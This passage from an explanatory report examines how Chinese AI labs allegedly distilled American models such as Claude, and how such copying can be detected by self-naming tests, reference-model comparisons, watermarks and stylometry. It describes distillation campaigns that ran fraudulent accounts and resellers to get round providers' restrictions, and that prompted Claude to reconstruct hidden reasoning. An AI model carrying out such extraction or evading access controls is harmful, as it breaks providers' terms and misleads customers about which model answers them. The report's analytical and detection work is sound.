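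Western companies have private data too. According to Luong, American laboratories use data that includes search results and social media feeds. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, scanned them and destroyed them. Some American research databases, including a large cancer registry, have begun to block Chinese users. Both sides therefore have exclusive access to some data, though often this access belongs to a single company rather than to all of a country's developers.

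DeepSeek and Moonshot own no large platform, so they have much the same access to WeChat or Douyin data as a Western laboratory. In its model card for V3.2, DeepSeek (2026) says it pretrains on public information from the internet and datasets licensed from other companies. It does not name the companies, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives it a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data. A licence could cover a platform's archive, but there is no sign that one does. DeepSeek may also base a small part of its post-training examples on what its users type, after anonymising it and unless they opt out. No rival has this data, though Western chatbot companies have the same kind from their own users.

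### Whether the difference shows in the models

*The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on traditional Chinese culture. Six were Chinese (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan 5.0 and Ant's Lingguang) and four were American (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4). The 629 questions covered subjects such as history, poetry, opera and famous people. The researchers switched off web search and extended reasoning so that the models had to rely on what they had learned.

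| Type of question | Number | Chinese models' average lead |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 456 | 6.52 points |
| Fill in the blank | 144 | 10.71 points |
| Short answer | 29 | 16.38 points |

Kimi K2 answered every multiple-choice and fill-in question correctly and got 24 of the 29 short answers right. GPT-5.1 scored 89.69% on multiple choice but got only 6 short answers right. When asked to recite three poems about the winter solstice, it gave one about the Cold Food Festival, which falls in spring, and another called "River Snow". The American models did worst on literary classics, poetry and famous figures. In the other subjects, their error rates were around 7%, close to those of the Chinese models.

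The largest gap, 16.38 points on short-answer questions, has the least evidence behind it. There were only 29 of these questions, each worth 3.4 points, so the lead amounts to fewer than five questions. The American average also covers only four models, and GPT-5.1's very low score pulls it down. Graders failed an answer from Claude about the origin of the imperial calendar because it was too brief, which may reflect the model's default style more than its knowledge. In their written discussion, Liu and colleagues list fill-in questions among those with the largest gaps but omit short-answer questions, where their own figures show a wider gap.

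More seriously, the questions were public. They came from GitHub, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 college culture competition as the source. A developer that collects more Chinese web pages is more likely to have picked up the questions and their answers, so a perfect score could partly reflect memory of the quiz.

Even taken at face value, the result doesn't suggest that platform data explains the gap. Kimi K2 did outstandingly well, and its developer, Moonshot, has no platform. Any developer can find classical poems and the names of Yuan dynasty plays on the open web. Liu and colleagues suggest differences in training data, localisation and emphasis as possible causes but did not test them. Emphasis seems the most likely. Microsoft, for instance, used very little of its multilingual web text, and if other American developers made similar choices, their models would have been trained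 on a poem by Du Fu far fewer times than Chinese ones. An American developer could probably close much of this gap by giving more weight to text it can already download.

More Chinese text can also change which account of a political event a model recalls most readily, especially when the question is in Chinese, so Li's claim about corpora and political stance is plausible to that extent. It is much less clear that such text would change how a model behaves when debugging a program or handling a customer's money. The OLMo experiment suggested that a model can learn a way of speaking without adopting it.

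Records of people at work would be more likely to affect how a model behaves, because developers can use them in post-training. In its draft plan, the National Data Administration asks for datasets on complex planning, decision-making and human-computer interaction, with experts labelling examples for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An agent that practised on thousands of tasks from Chinese hospitals and government offices might learn different habits about when to defer to a superior or ask before acting. This is speculation for now, as the plan runs to 2028 and none of the leading Chinese developers has reported training a general model on such data.

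## How much have Chinese models been trained on the outputs of Western ones?

Some Chinese developers have certainly trained models on the outputs of Western ones, because they have described doing so in published papers. People disagree about the scale of the practice and its importance. US security agencies call it the core of how China's leading laboratories build models, while people who know those laboratories describe it as one ingredient among several. Most of the evidence about the leading models comes from American companies' records of who used their services, and outsiders can't inspect those records.

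### From a teacher's answers to a trained student

A laboratory that wants its model to program better might send tens of thousands of programming tasks to the teacher model and save the replies. A reply may be just a finished program, but it is more useful if it includes a reasoning trace (the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer) or the full record of an agent's work, with every command and its result. Anthropic now returns only a summary of Claude's reasoning, partly to make copying harder, and laboratories have looked for other ways to obtain reasoning traces. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek gave Claude completed answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them.

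The laboratory then filters the replies. Software can run a program against tests or compare a mathematical result with the known answer, and a model can score replies that have no single correct form. The laboratory uses the remaining replies for fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of text. The loss is the same as in pretraining, −log *q* for each token, but the teacher wrote the tokens.

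Fine-tuning of this kind can bring the student close to the teacher even though the laboratory never sees the teacher's weights. Write *T*(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the teacher gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and *S*(*y*|*x*) for the student's probability. Averaged over the teacher's replies, the student's loss is

E[−log *S*(*y*|*x*)] = H(*T*) + KL(*T*‖*S*).

The first term measures how varied the teacher's replies are, and the student can't change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the student can lower the loss only by imitating the teacher, in wording and habits as well as correct answers. Training directly pushes the student to do this only on prompts like those in the collection. If the replies are filtered to keep only those that passed a test,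 the student learns to imitate the teacher's successes rather than all its replies.

A laboratory can instead use the teacher as a judge that scores the student's answers against a rubric (a list of what a good answer should contain). In a simpler version, called rejection sampling, the student writes several answers, the teacher picks the best, and the laboratory fine-tunes the student on that one. Either way, the student learns the teacher's standards from text the student wrote itself. The teacher can also create tasks, clean data or write training software, and the student may then see very little of the teacher's text.

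Distillation is legal in itself, and developers routinely use it on their own large models to make cheaper ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Anthropic says Chinese labs get access anyway through resellers, which run large networks of accounts under false identities.

### What Chinese researchers have published

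Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and translated them with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

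Even if each example ran to 5,000 tokens, the whole set would be only about 54 million tokens, or three millionths of the 18 trillion used to pretrain Qwen2.5. Distillation can be useful at this scale because the base model already has most of the knowledge, and the examples mostly teach it how to use that knowledge. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

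In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described a more systematic method. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the replies, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of programming agents. These plans helped train a smaller model to organise such work.

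These papers are good evidence that the practice is common, since the researchers had no reason to invent it. They are much weaker evidence about the flagship models, because the students in these examples were smaller models or academic projects. AsiaOne reports that, in official documents, the government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but does not tell companies to distil American models.

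### What American companies and officials allege

In 2024, Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation and had disguised their access by going through other companies' services. DeepSeek has acknowledged only that R1's base model may have learned from OpenAI's answers indirectly, through web pages. Both accounts could be true, since DeepSeek's concerns pretraining text and OpenAI's concerns deliberate collection.

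The same month, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and a reply, from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to two US senators on 10 June about a larger campaign, in which operators affiliated with Alibaba produced 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. A few months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the count for Alibaba and added Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), the phone maker Xiaomi and SenseTime to the companies it had named.

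| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
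| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

The September figures cover different periods, so they aren't a reliable way to rank the companies. They also count exchanges rather than training examples. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up replies it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering, such as building its training infrastructure. But the counts leave out text that a laboratory buys. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax used a shell company to run a reseller offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the exchanges of the reseller's customers.

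Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or roughly 7,700 tokens each. The 100 billion tokens would be a large amount for post-training, but they are under 1% of the 15.5 trillion used to pretrain Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose total is public.

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, help from other companies that had seen the same users. For Moonshot, the account data matched the public profiles of senior staff. These claims are specific enough to take seriously, but Anthropic has a commercial interest because it competes with these companies. It also supports the export controls on chips, and has argued that distillation makes them look less effective than they are because people mistake copied capabilities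 for Chinese innovation.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's replies as if their own models had written them. It says it counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period. If this is right, customers who used Kimi to check Claude's work may have had Claude checking itself. Researchers who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service at the time may also have been testing Claude, which they could avoid by running the published weights themselves.

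On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, he said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. At that point, most of the public evidence still came from the companies that had complained. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), an article arguing for tough American measures, conceded that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory's work.

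### The September advisory and its dates

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published by the NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September 2026, makes the strongest official claim so far. It describes distillation as the "critical core" of model development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are weak evidence for it. A laboratory that sends Claude millions of requests must expect some benefit, but it might settle for a modest improvement, especially if the requests cost little compared with its training runs.

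The agencies also list the American models that each company used, but some of the dates are inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The table compares the dates of four of the twelve models with the dates of these releases and of two later versions of V3.

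| American model | Released | In time for V3 or R1? | In time for V3.1 (21 August 2025)? | In time for V3.2 (December 2025)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | No | Barely | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | No | No | Yes |

Of the twelve, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available before R1. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released after the agencies' period, which ends in mid-2025. The most charitable explanation is that "V3" means the whole series up to V3.2 and the period is wrong by several months.

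That reading weakens another of the agencies' arguments. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. But that figure is for the original V3, and no model released in 2025 can have contributed to it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have, but the agencies give no amounts. (The figure is misleading in a simpler way if anyone takes it for DeepSeek's whole budget, since it covers only the computing for the training run.)

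The lists have other oddities. The agencies name Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, though a later version of M2 could have used it. They also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, but it is an open-weight OpenAI model, so using it involved no evasion. These oddities are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which American models were used to train which Chinese ones, but they don't refute the general charge, which Anthropic's records independently support.

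### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable

The most contested claim is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 22 July 2026, six days after K3 launched, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build it, according to Digital Journal's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026). The next day, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported researchers' objection that there was no evidence for this. In September the three agencies repeated the charge, saying that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3.

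Moonshot had little time to train K3 on Fable 5's outputs, because Fable was available for only about three days in June and fifteen in July before K3 launched on 16 July. Anthropic launched Fable on 9 June, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

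Even so, Moonshot could have collected a useful amount. By Anthropic's count, it averaged about 250,000 exchanges with Claude a day from May to July. At 7,700 tokens each, the three days in June would have yielded almost 6 billion tokens, and all eighteen days about 35 billion. Epoch AI puts the amount needed to distil DeepSeek-R1 at around 4 billion tokens. The Moonshot estimates are upper-end figures, because they assume that it moved all its traffic to Fable immediately and could train on everything it got back. A fast switch is plausible, since MiniMax had earlier redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

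The timing limits how much such data could have influenced K3. The blogger Zvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that the model's reported training cutoff is early 2026, months before Fable's launch, so Fable can hardly have shaped its pretraining. Moonshot could have used Fable's replies from June in the last weeks of post-training, but replies from mid-July would have come too late to matter much.

Anthropic's own September report is a bigger problem for the accusation. It says that the campaigns it attributed to Chinese laboratories targeted its Opus models, which rank below Fable, and that only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models. The attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. Its account of Moonshot mentions Opus but not Fable. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic lacks, for example about transcripts bought from resellers, but Anthropic had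 strong reason to mention it if Moonshot had copied its best public model. On the public evidence, K3 probably learned something from Claude Opus, but the claim about Fable is unproven.

Moonshot attributes K3's progress to a new design and better data recipes. K3 could still have been trained on Western models' outputs, because a data recipe can include text generated by another model.

### What China says, and what others do

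China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory on 9 September by calling the allegations groundless, accusing Washington of trying to suppress competition and threatening countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article by Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry also described distillation as a common and neutral technique by which models learn from one another, so its response was more a defence of the practice than a denial that it happened. Chinese officials had taken much the same line in private talks with the US Commerce Department in July. They said then that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

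In July the ministry said that many American companies had themselves used Chinese models for distillation. It has a point, although the circumstances differ. NVIDIA, for instance, rewrote web pages with a Qwen model whose weights Alibaba had published for others to use. American companies have also distilled each other's closed models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has admitted distilling OpenAI's. Whether a company broke a rival's terms matters to lawyers and governments, but it doesn't affect how alike the resulting models are. Distillation between American companies, or of Chinese models by American companies, therefore reduces independence just as much.

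### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because progress through copying would mean the chip controls are working better than they seem to be, while other explanations would give Chinese engineers more of the credit.

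Nathan Lambert, who has built open models and argues in their favour, thinks K3 proves Washington wrong. In *Kimi K3* he wrote that distillation from closed American models contributed at most "to a relatively small degree", and that Moonshot was solving many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic with far fewer resources. He argues mainly that K3 is too good for copying to explain. It ranked third on one broad index of model quality, behind only Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and first on a test of website design. That isn't decisive, since Lambert also notes that a model can outperform the one it was distilled from. But Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and so has some reason to say the opposite, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, in a post that Zvi quotes.

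Zvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly played a part but is "nothing close to the whole story", and adds that Moonshot would do it even if it helped only a little. He also reports an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind the American frontier. Its post-training was closer, which Zvi attributes partly to distillation. This fits how distillation works, since a few billion tokens from a teacher model can teach a model how to tackle a long programming job but can't replace the trillions of tokens from which it learned about the world.

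Another commentator, Gavin Leech, guessed that distillation from Claude accounted for 15% of what he called K3's outsized benchmark gains: 3% from imitating outputs, 5% from Moonshot's own generated data graded by leading models, and 7% from rejection sampling with leading models as judges. His guesses cover only test scores. If the proportions are even roughly right, Claude influenced K3 more through grading than through outputs for it to imitate, and a search for Claude's phrases in K3's output would miss most of that influence.

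Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much computing power distillation can save. The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train smaller Qwen models. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A Qwen student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. On some narrow tests, such students matched ordinary models with many times more pretraining. The saving was smaller across a wider range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training.

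From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing needed for broad capabilities by a factor of several. That would be a large advantage, but not enough to close the gap, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Developers also can't get strong reasoning across many kinds of task from copied traces alone. They need large-scale reinforcement learning, so they have to build the tasks and pay for the computing themselves.

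The estimates are less certain for a model like K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Most of the experiments train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, whereas K3 may be as large as the Claude models it learned from. Anthropic says that distillation gave significant gains in areas such as coding and tool use in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories collected. Lambert also thinks that 100 billion tokens from Claude could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He and Anthropic therefore disagree mainly about how much of a finished model's quality comes from post-training.

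Test scores may be the wrong measure of independence. Post-training supplies only a small part of what a model knows, but it strongly influences how the model addresses users, when it refuses and what it does when a task goes wrong. If a laboratory takes 15% of its progress from Claude and nearly all of that enters during post-training, its model could behave much more like Claude than the 15% suggests. But if the borrowed examples were nearly all about code and the laboratory taught everything else itself, the two models could behave quite differently. The number of accounts and exchanges isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

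## Can borrowed training be detected in the models themselves?

Borrowed training can sometimes be detected, but the best methods work poorly on the Western models that Chinese laboratories are accused of copying. Copied weights can be detected by comparing the two models' weights directly. Training on another model's text leaves only indirect traces, such as giving the other model's name as its own or writing in a similar style.

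### Models that give the wrong name

Soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, and many took this as proof that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI. The reverse happened in 2026. Within hours of Anthropic launching Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, the model told some users who asked in Chinese what it was that it was Qwen. Gjorgjievski (2026) collected the reports in *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* One user suspected a dishonest reseller, but got the same answer from Anthropic's official service. Others were told the model was DeepSeek or Claude, and one got the right name by asking in English.

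Web text can cause both errors. A model can't look up its own name, so it produces a likely reply. If its training pages contain many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT, "ChatGPT" is a likely reply. On Chinese pages, the chatbot may well be Qwen or DeepSeek. Developers can use post-training to teach a model its name, or put the name in a hidden instruction. Without such an instruction, a model's answer is often a guess based on its training data, according to a reply in *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a thread on Google's developer forum. The OLMo experiment fits this explanation, since post-training puts a model in the role of an assistant and the web text can then supply the name.

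Gjorgjievski thinks stray Chinese web text is a more likely cause than distillation from Qwen. He argues that a distilled model would give the same wrong name every time. That argument is weak, because models pick their words partly at random, and DeepSeek-V3 didn't always call itself ChatGPT either. A better reason to doubt distillation as the cause in both cases is that a laboratory that wants another model's programming skill has little use for its answers to "who are you?"

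ZenMux's *Data Explorer* has the largest set of such answers. ZenMux, a service that provides access to many companies' models, put the question to 48 models in ten languages and collected 50,700 replies. About 84.5% named the right developer and 8.2% named another one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash named OpenAI in 77.1% of its replies and DeepSeek in only 8.4%, although the older V4-Flash was right 96.6% of the time. A change in how DeepSeek taught the model its name would explain this sudden drop more easily than a huge increase in OpenAI text in the training data.

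Which developer a model names also depends on the language of the question. Tencent's Hy3 preview named Tencent in 98.2% of its replies in simplified Chinese but only 0.9% of those in French, although the same training produced both. Claude Opus 4.8 named Anthropic in 67.3% of its replies in simplified Chinese and in over 93% in every other language. When it named another developer, it named DeepSeek or OpenAI, never Alibaba.

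In January 2025, Lee, Zhou and colleagues tried to measure these slips in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. They started with 50 prompts meant to get past a model's trained self-description. A program rewrote the prompts that worked and tried the new versions, and GPT-4o mini judged the replies. Their strict score is the share of attempts in which a model falsely claimed to be another known model. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max both scored 0.25, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.29. Qwen-Max's replies often mentioned Claude. Claude and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no suspicious replies.

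The score probably depends mostly on how well the developer taught the model its name in post-training, although Lee and colleagues read a high score as a sign of heavy distillation. In their results, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.288, higher than DeepSeek-V3, and the version post-trained as an assistant scored 0.082. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.211 and its assistant version scored zero. Post-training can't undo what a model learned from a rival's text, but it can teach the model a name.

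They also had a model rate how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. Even then, a model's country of origin was a poor guide to its score. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17, close to the 4.24 of another version of GPT-4o. But Doubao scored 3.72, about the same as Claude's 3.74, and Microsoft's Phi-4 tied with Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

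Resemblance between models is hard to interpret because some text is easy for any model to predict. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how much the suspected student has changed from an earlier model in the same family. The method also requires a list of candidate teachers.

The investigator first puts the same questions, about 200 of them, to every candidate teacher. The student and the reference then process the candidates' answers without writing anything themselves. Write ℓ_S for the student's average loss per token on an answer and ℓ_R for the reference's. The candidate's score on that answer is

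*f* = ℓ_R − ℓ_S.

The score is positive if the student predicts the answer better than its earlier relative. The candidate with the highest average score is the most likely teacher. Here is an invented example with two candidates.

| Candidate | Reference's loss | Student's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.30 |

B is more likely to be the teacher, because the student gives a typical token of B's text about 35% more probability than the reference does (e^0.30 ≈ 1.35), compared with 5% more for A's text. The student's loss is lower on A's text, but so is the reference's, so the student's loss alone is not good evidence that A was the teacher.

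To test the method, Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small models as students, each time on about 1,000 answers from a single teacher, which was Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.3 70B or OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. They kept the 19 students whose mathematics had improved. The candidates were the three teachers and a fourth model that had taught none of the students. The method identified the right teacher for all 19. Using the student's loss alone never identified the right one when the teacher was Qwen or GPT-OSS. In a separate run, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven public models known to have been trained on R1's outputs.

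However, that last result depended on R1's reasoning traces. On one set of questions, R1 wrote about 5,100 words per reply, but the final answer took up only about 280 of them. When the researchers tested the method on R1's final answers alone, its accuracy fell to zero. The method is therefore least reliable for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the teachers most relevant to this dispute, because both companies show customers only summaries of their models' reasoning.

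An investigator also can't be sure that the true teacher is on the list. Rawat and colleagues therefore report distillation only if the top candidate beats the runner-up by more than a threshold on both of two sets of questions. (In the example above, B's lead is 0.25.) They set the threshold using students whose teachers they knew. When these included other students of the same teacher, the test detected distillation in 13 of 19 cases, and it produced no false positives when they took the true teacher off the list. When they set the threshold without any students of that teacher, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. The higher error rate is more realistic, because someone checking a new Kimi model for traces of Claude will rarely have models known to be students of Claude to set the threshold with.

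### Three disputed cases

Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to models whose teachers only the developers know. The clearest result concerns QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. Compared with its preview version from November 2024, it had moved much further towards DeepSeek-R1, which came out in between, than towards any other candidate. Conditions were good for the method, because the preview used as the reference was a close relative and R1's traces are public. If the result is right, Alibaba's model learned from that of another Chinese laboratory, DeepSeek.

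For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. But the reference model here was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is much smaller and older, so many things besides a teacher could explain the difference. A second test used o1's unusually frequent use of characters outside the basic English set. It measured how much worse a model predicts o1's text after software replaces those characters with codes. The difference was 0.06 to 0.07 for students deliberately trained on o1, and 0.94 for R1.

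The poor reference may well explain why R1's gap is thirteen times as large as the gap in real students of o1, so the ratio doesn't mean that R1 copied thirteen times as much. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap fell from 0.83 to 0.32 when the researchers replaced one reference with a more closely related model. These tests are consistent with OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek but add little support for it.

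GPT-OSS produced the oddest result. It has no suitable earlier version, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model, instead. DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest as likely sources of its training data. Taken literally, this would mean that OpenAI had trained on Chinese models' outputs, but Rawat and colleagues call this highly uncertain. R1, QwQ and GPT-OSS may all have learned from o1, which would rank too low because its full reasoning is hidden. The method can therefore identify a model that learned from the same source rather than the source itself.

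One of the six authors works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and has an obvious interest in the finding about R1. But the researchers published their code and a result that is awkward for OpenAI.

The method needs the probabilities that the student assigns to other models' text, which outsiders can readily get only if the student's weights are open. They can therefore test DeepSeek or Kimi for Western teachers, but not Claude or Gemini for Chinese ones. Evidence of copying by Chinese developers would accumulate faster even if both sides copied equally.

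### Marks planted by the teacher's owner

A company that expects others to train on its model's output can make the copying easier to prove by watermarking that output. In a common method, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which half of the vocabulary counts as "green" for the next token, and the model chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers notice little, but another model trained on the text picks up a weaker form of the same bias. The company can then use the key to check whether a suspected copy favours green tokens.

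If the student chooses green tokens at a rate *g* over *n* test passages, the probability of a rate at least that high by chance is at most

*p* = exp(−2*n*(*g* − ½)²).

Suppose the rate is 52%. With 1,000 passages *p* is 0.45, which is no evidence, but with 10,000 it is about 0.0003. A weak mark can therefore provide convincing evidence if the owner can test enough passages.

The mark lowers the quality of the teacher's output because it sometimes displaces a better word. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2026) reduced this loss by favoring green tokens to which a stand-in for the student already assigns high probability, since a student learns these more easily. With the teacher's accuracy on school mathematics held equal, *p* fell from 0.09 to 0.01. The students were small models with about 3 billion parameters, and the mark weakened as the researchers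 mixed in unmarked text.

Anthropic's public case against the Chinese laboratories relies on account records rather than a mark like this. A mark could establish whether a model had learned from Claude's text, but not how the laboratory obtained that text, because Claude's output would still carry the mark after someone copied it onto the web.

### Why Kimi K3 reads like Claude

The most striking recent evidence comes from prose style. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, had 34 models from 11 laboratories write stories, news articles and opinion pieces in English. They gave each text to several leading models and asked which model had written it, without offering a list to choose from. The three most accurate, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, named the right laboratory for about 98% or more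 of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Even Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory for only 35% of the texts from the other eight.

All three wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable 5.2 had correctly identified Moonshot as the developer for 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the two releases before K3, but it never did so for K3. Most texts by Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models were attributed to GPT. Resemblance to a leading American model is not limited to Chinese models, since most texts by Grok 4.7, from the American company xAI, were also attributed to GPT. xAI has admitted distilling OpenAI's models.

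A more mundane explanation is that a model guesses a famous name when it doesn't recognize a style. Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026, after K2.6 came out but before K3 did, so it could not have learned K3's style. It also guesses famous names too often. When it answered Anthropic, it was right only 51% of the time, and when it answered OpenAI, only 39%. Desai and colleagues accept that this explains most of the cases in which the detectors attributed open models' texts to Claude. For example, Opus 5.5 and Gemini attributed about 90% of the old Kimi K2's texts to Claude but cited few of Claude's distinctive traits.

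All three detectors cited a dry wit in K3 and GLM-5.3 that they also found in Claude's writing. Opus 5.5 also cited endings that return to the opening, and Gemini cited dashes with spaces around them. They cited these traits far less often for earlier Kimi and GLM models. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed models that OpenAI and Google released after it, so a model's newness alone doesn't prevent detection. If K3 still wrote like K2.5, Fable 5.2 would probably have recognised it as Moonshot's.

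Detectors might still invent reasons to fit their guesses, so Desai and colleagues also used stylometry, the statistical comparison of measurable features of style, which doesn't require any model to recognise a name. They found the same shifts, even after removing the information-dense style that recent models share. This is good evidence that K3's prose moved towards Claude's. The timing also fits Anthropic's account of Moonshot's heavy use of Claude from May to July.

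Comparing these results with the names that ZenMux recorded shows how little a name is worth as evidence.

| Model | Developer it names | Its prose reads as |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (K3 for prose) | Moonshot, 100% | Claude |
| GLM-5.3 (two variants for names) | Z.ai, over 98% | Claude |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax, 96.3%; Anthropic, 3.6% | GPT |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax, 39.7%; OpenAI, 18.4% | GPT |
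| Grok 4.7 | xAI, 94.3%; Anthropic, 3.9% | GPT |

The two models whose prose most resembles Claude's almost never identify themselves as Claude. MiniMax M3 and Grok 4.7 usually name Anthropic when they get their developer wrong, although their prose resembles GPT's. Only M3.1 Flash gives similar results on the tests of prose style and self-identification.

### From a likely teacher to a share of ability

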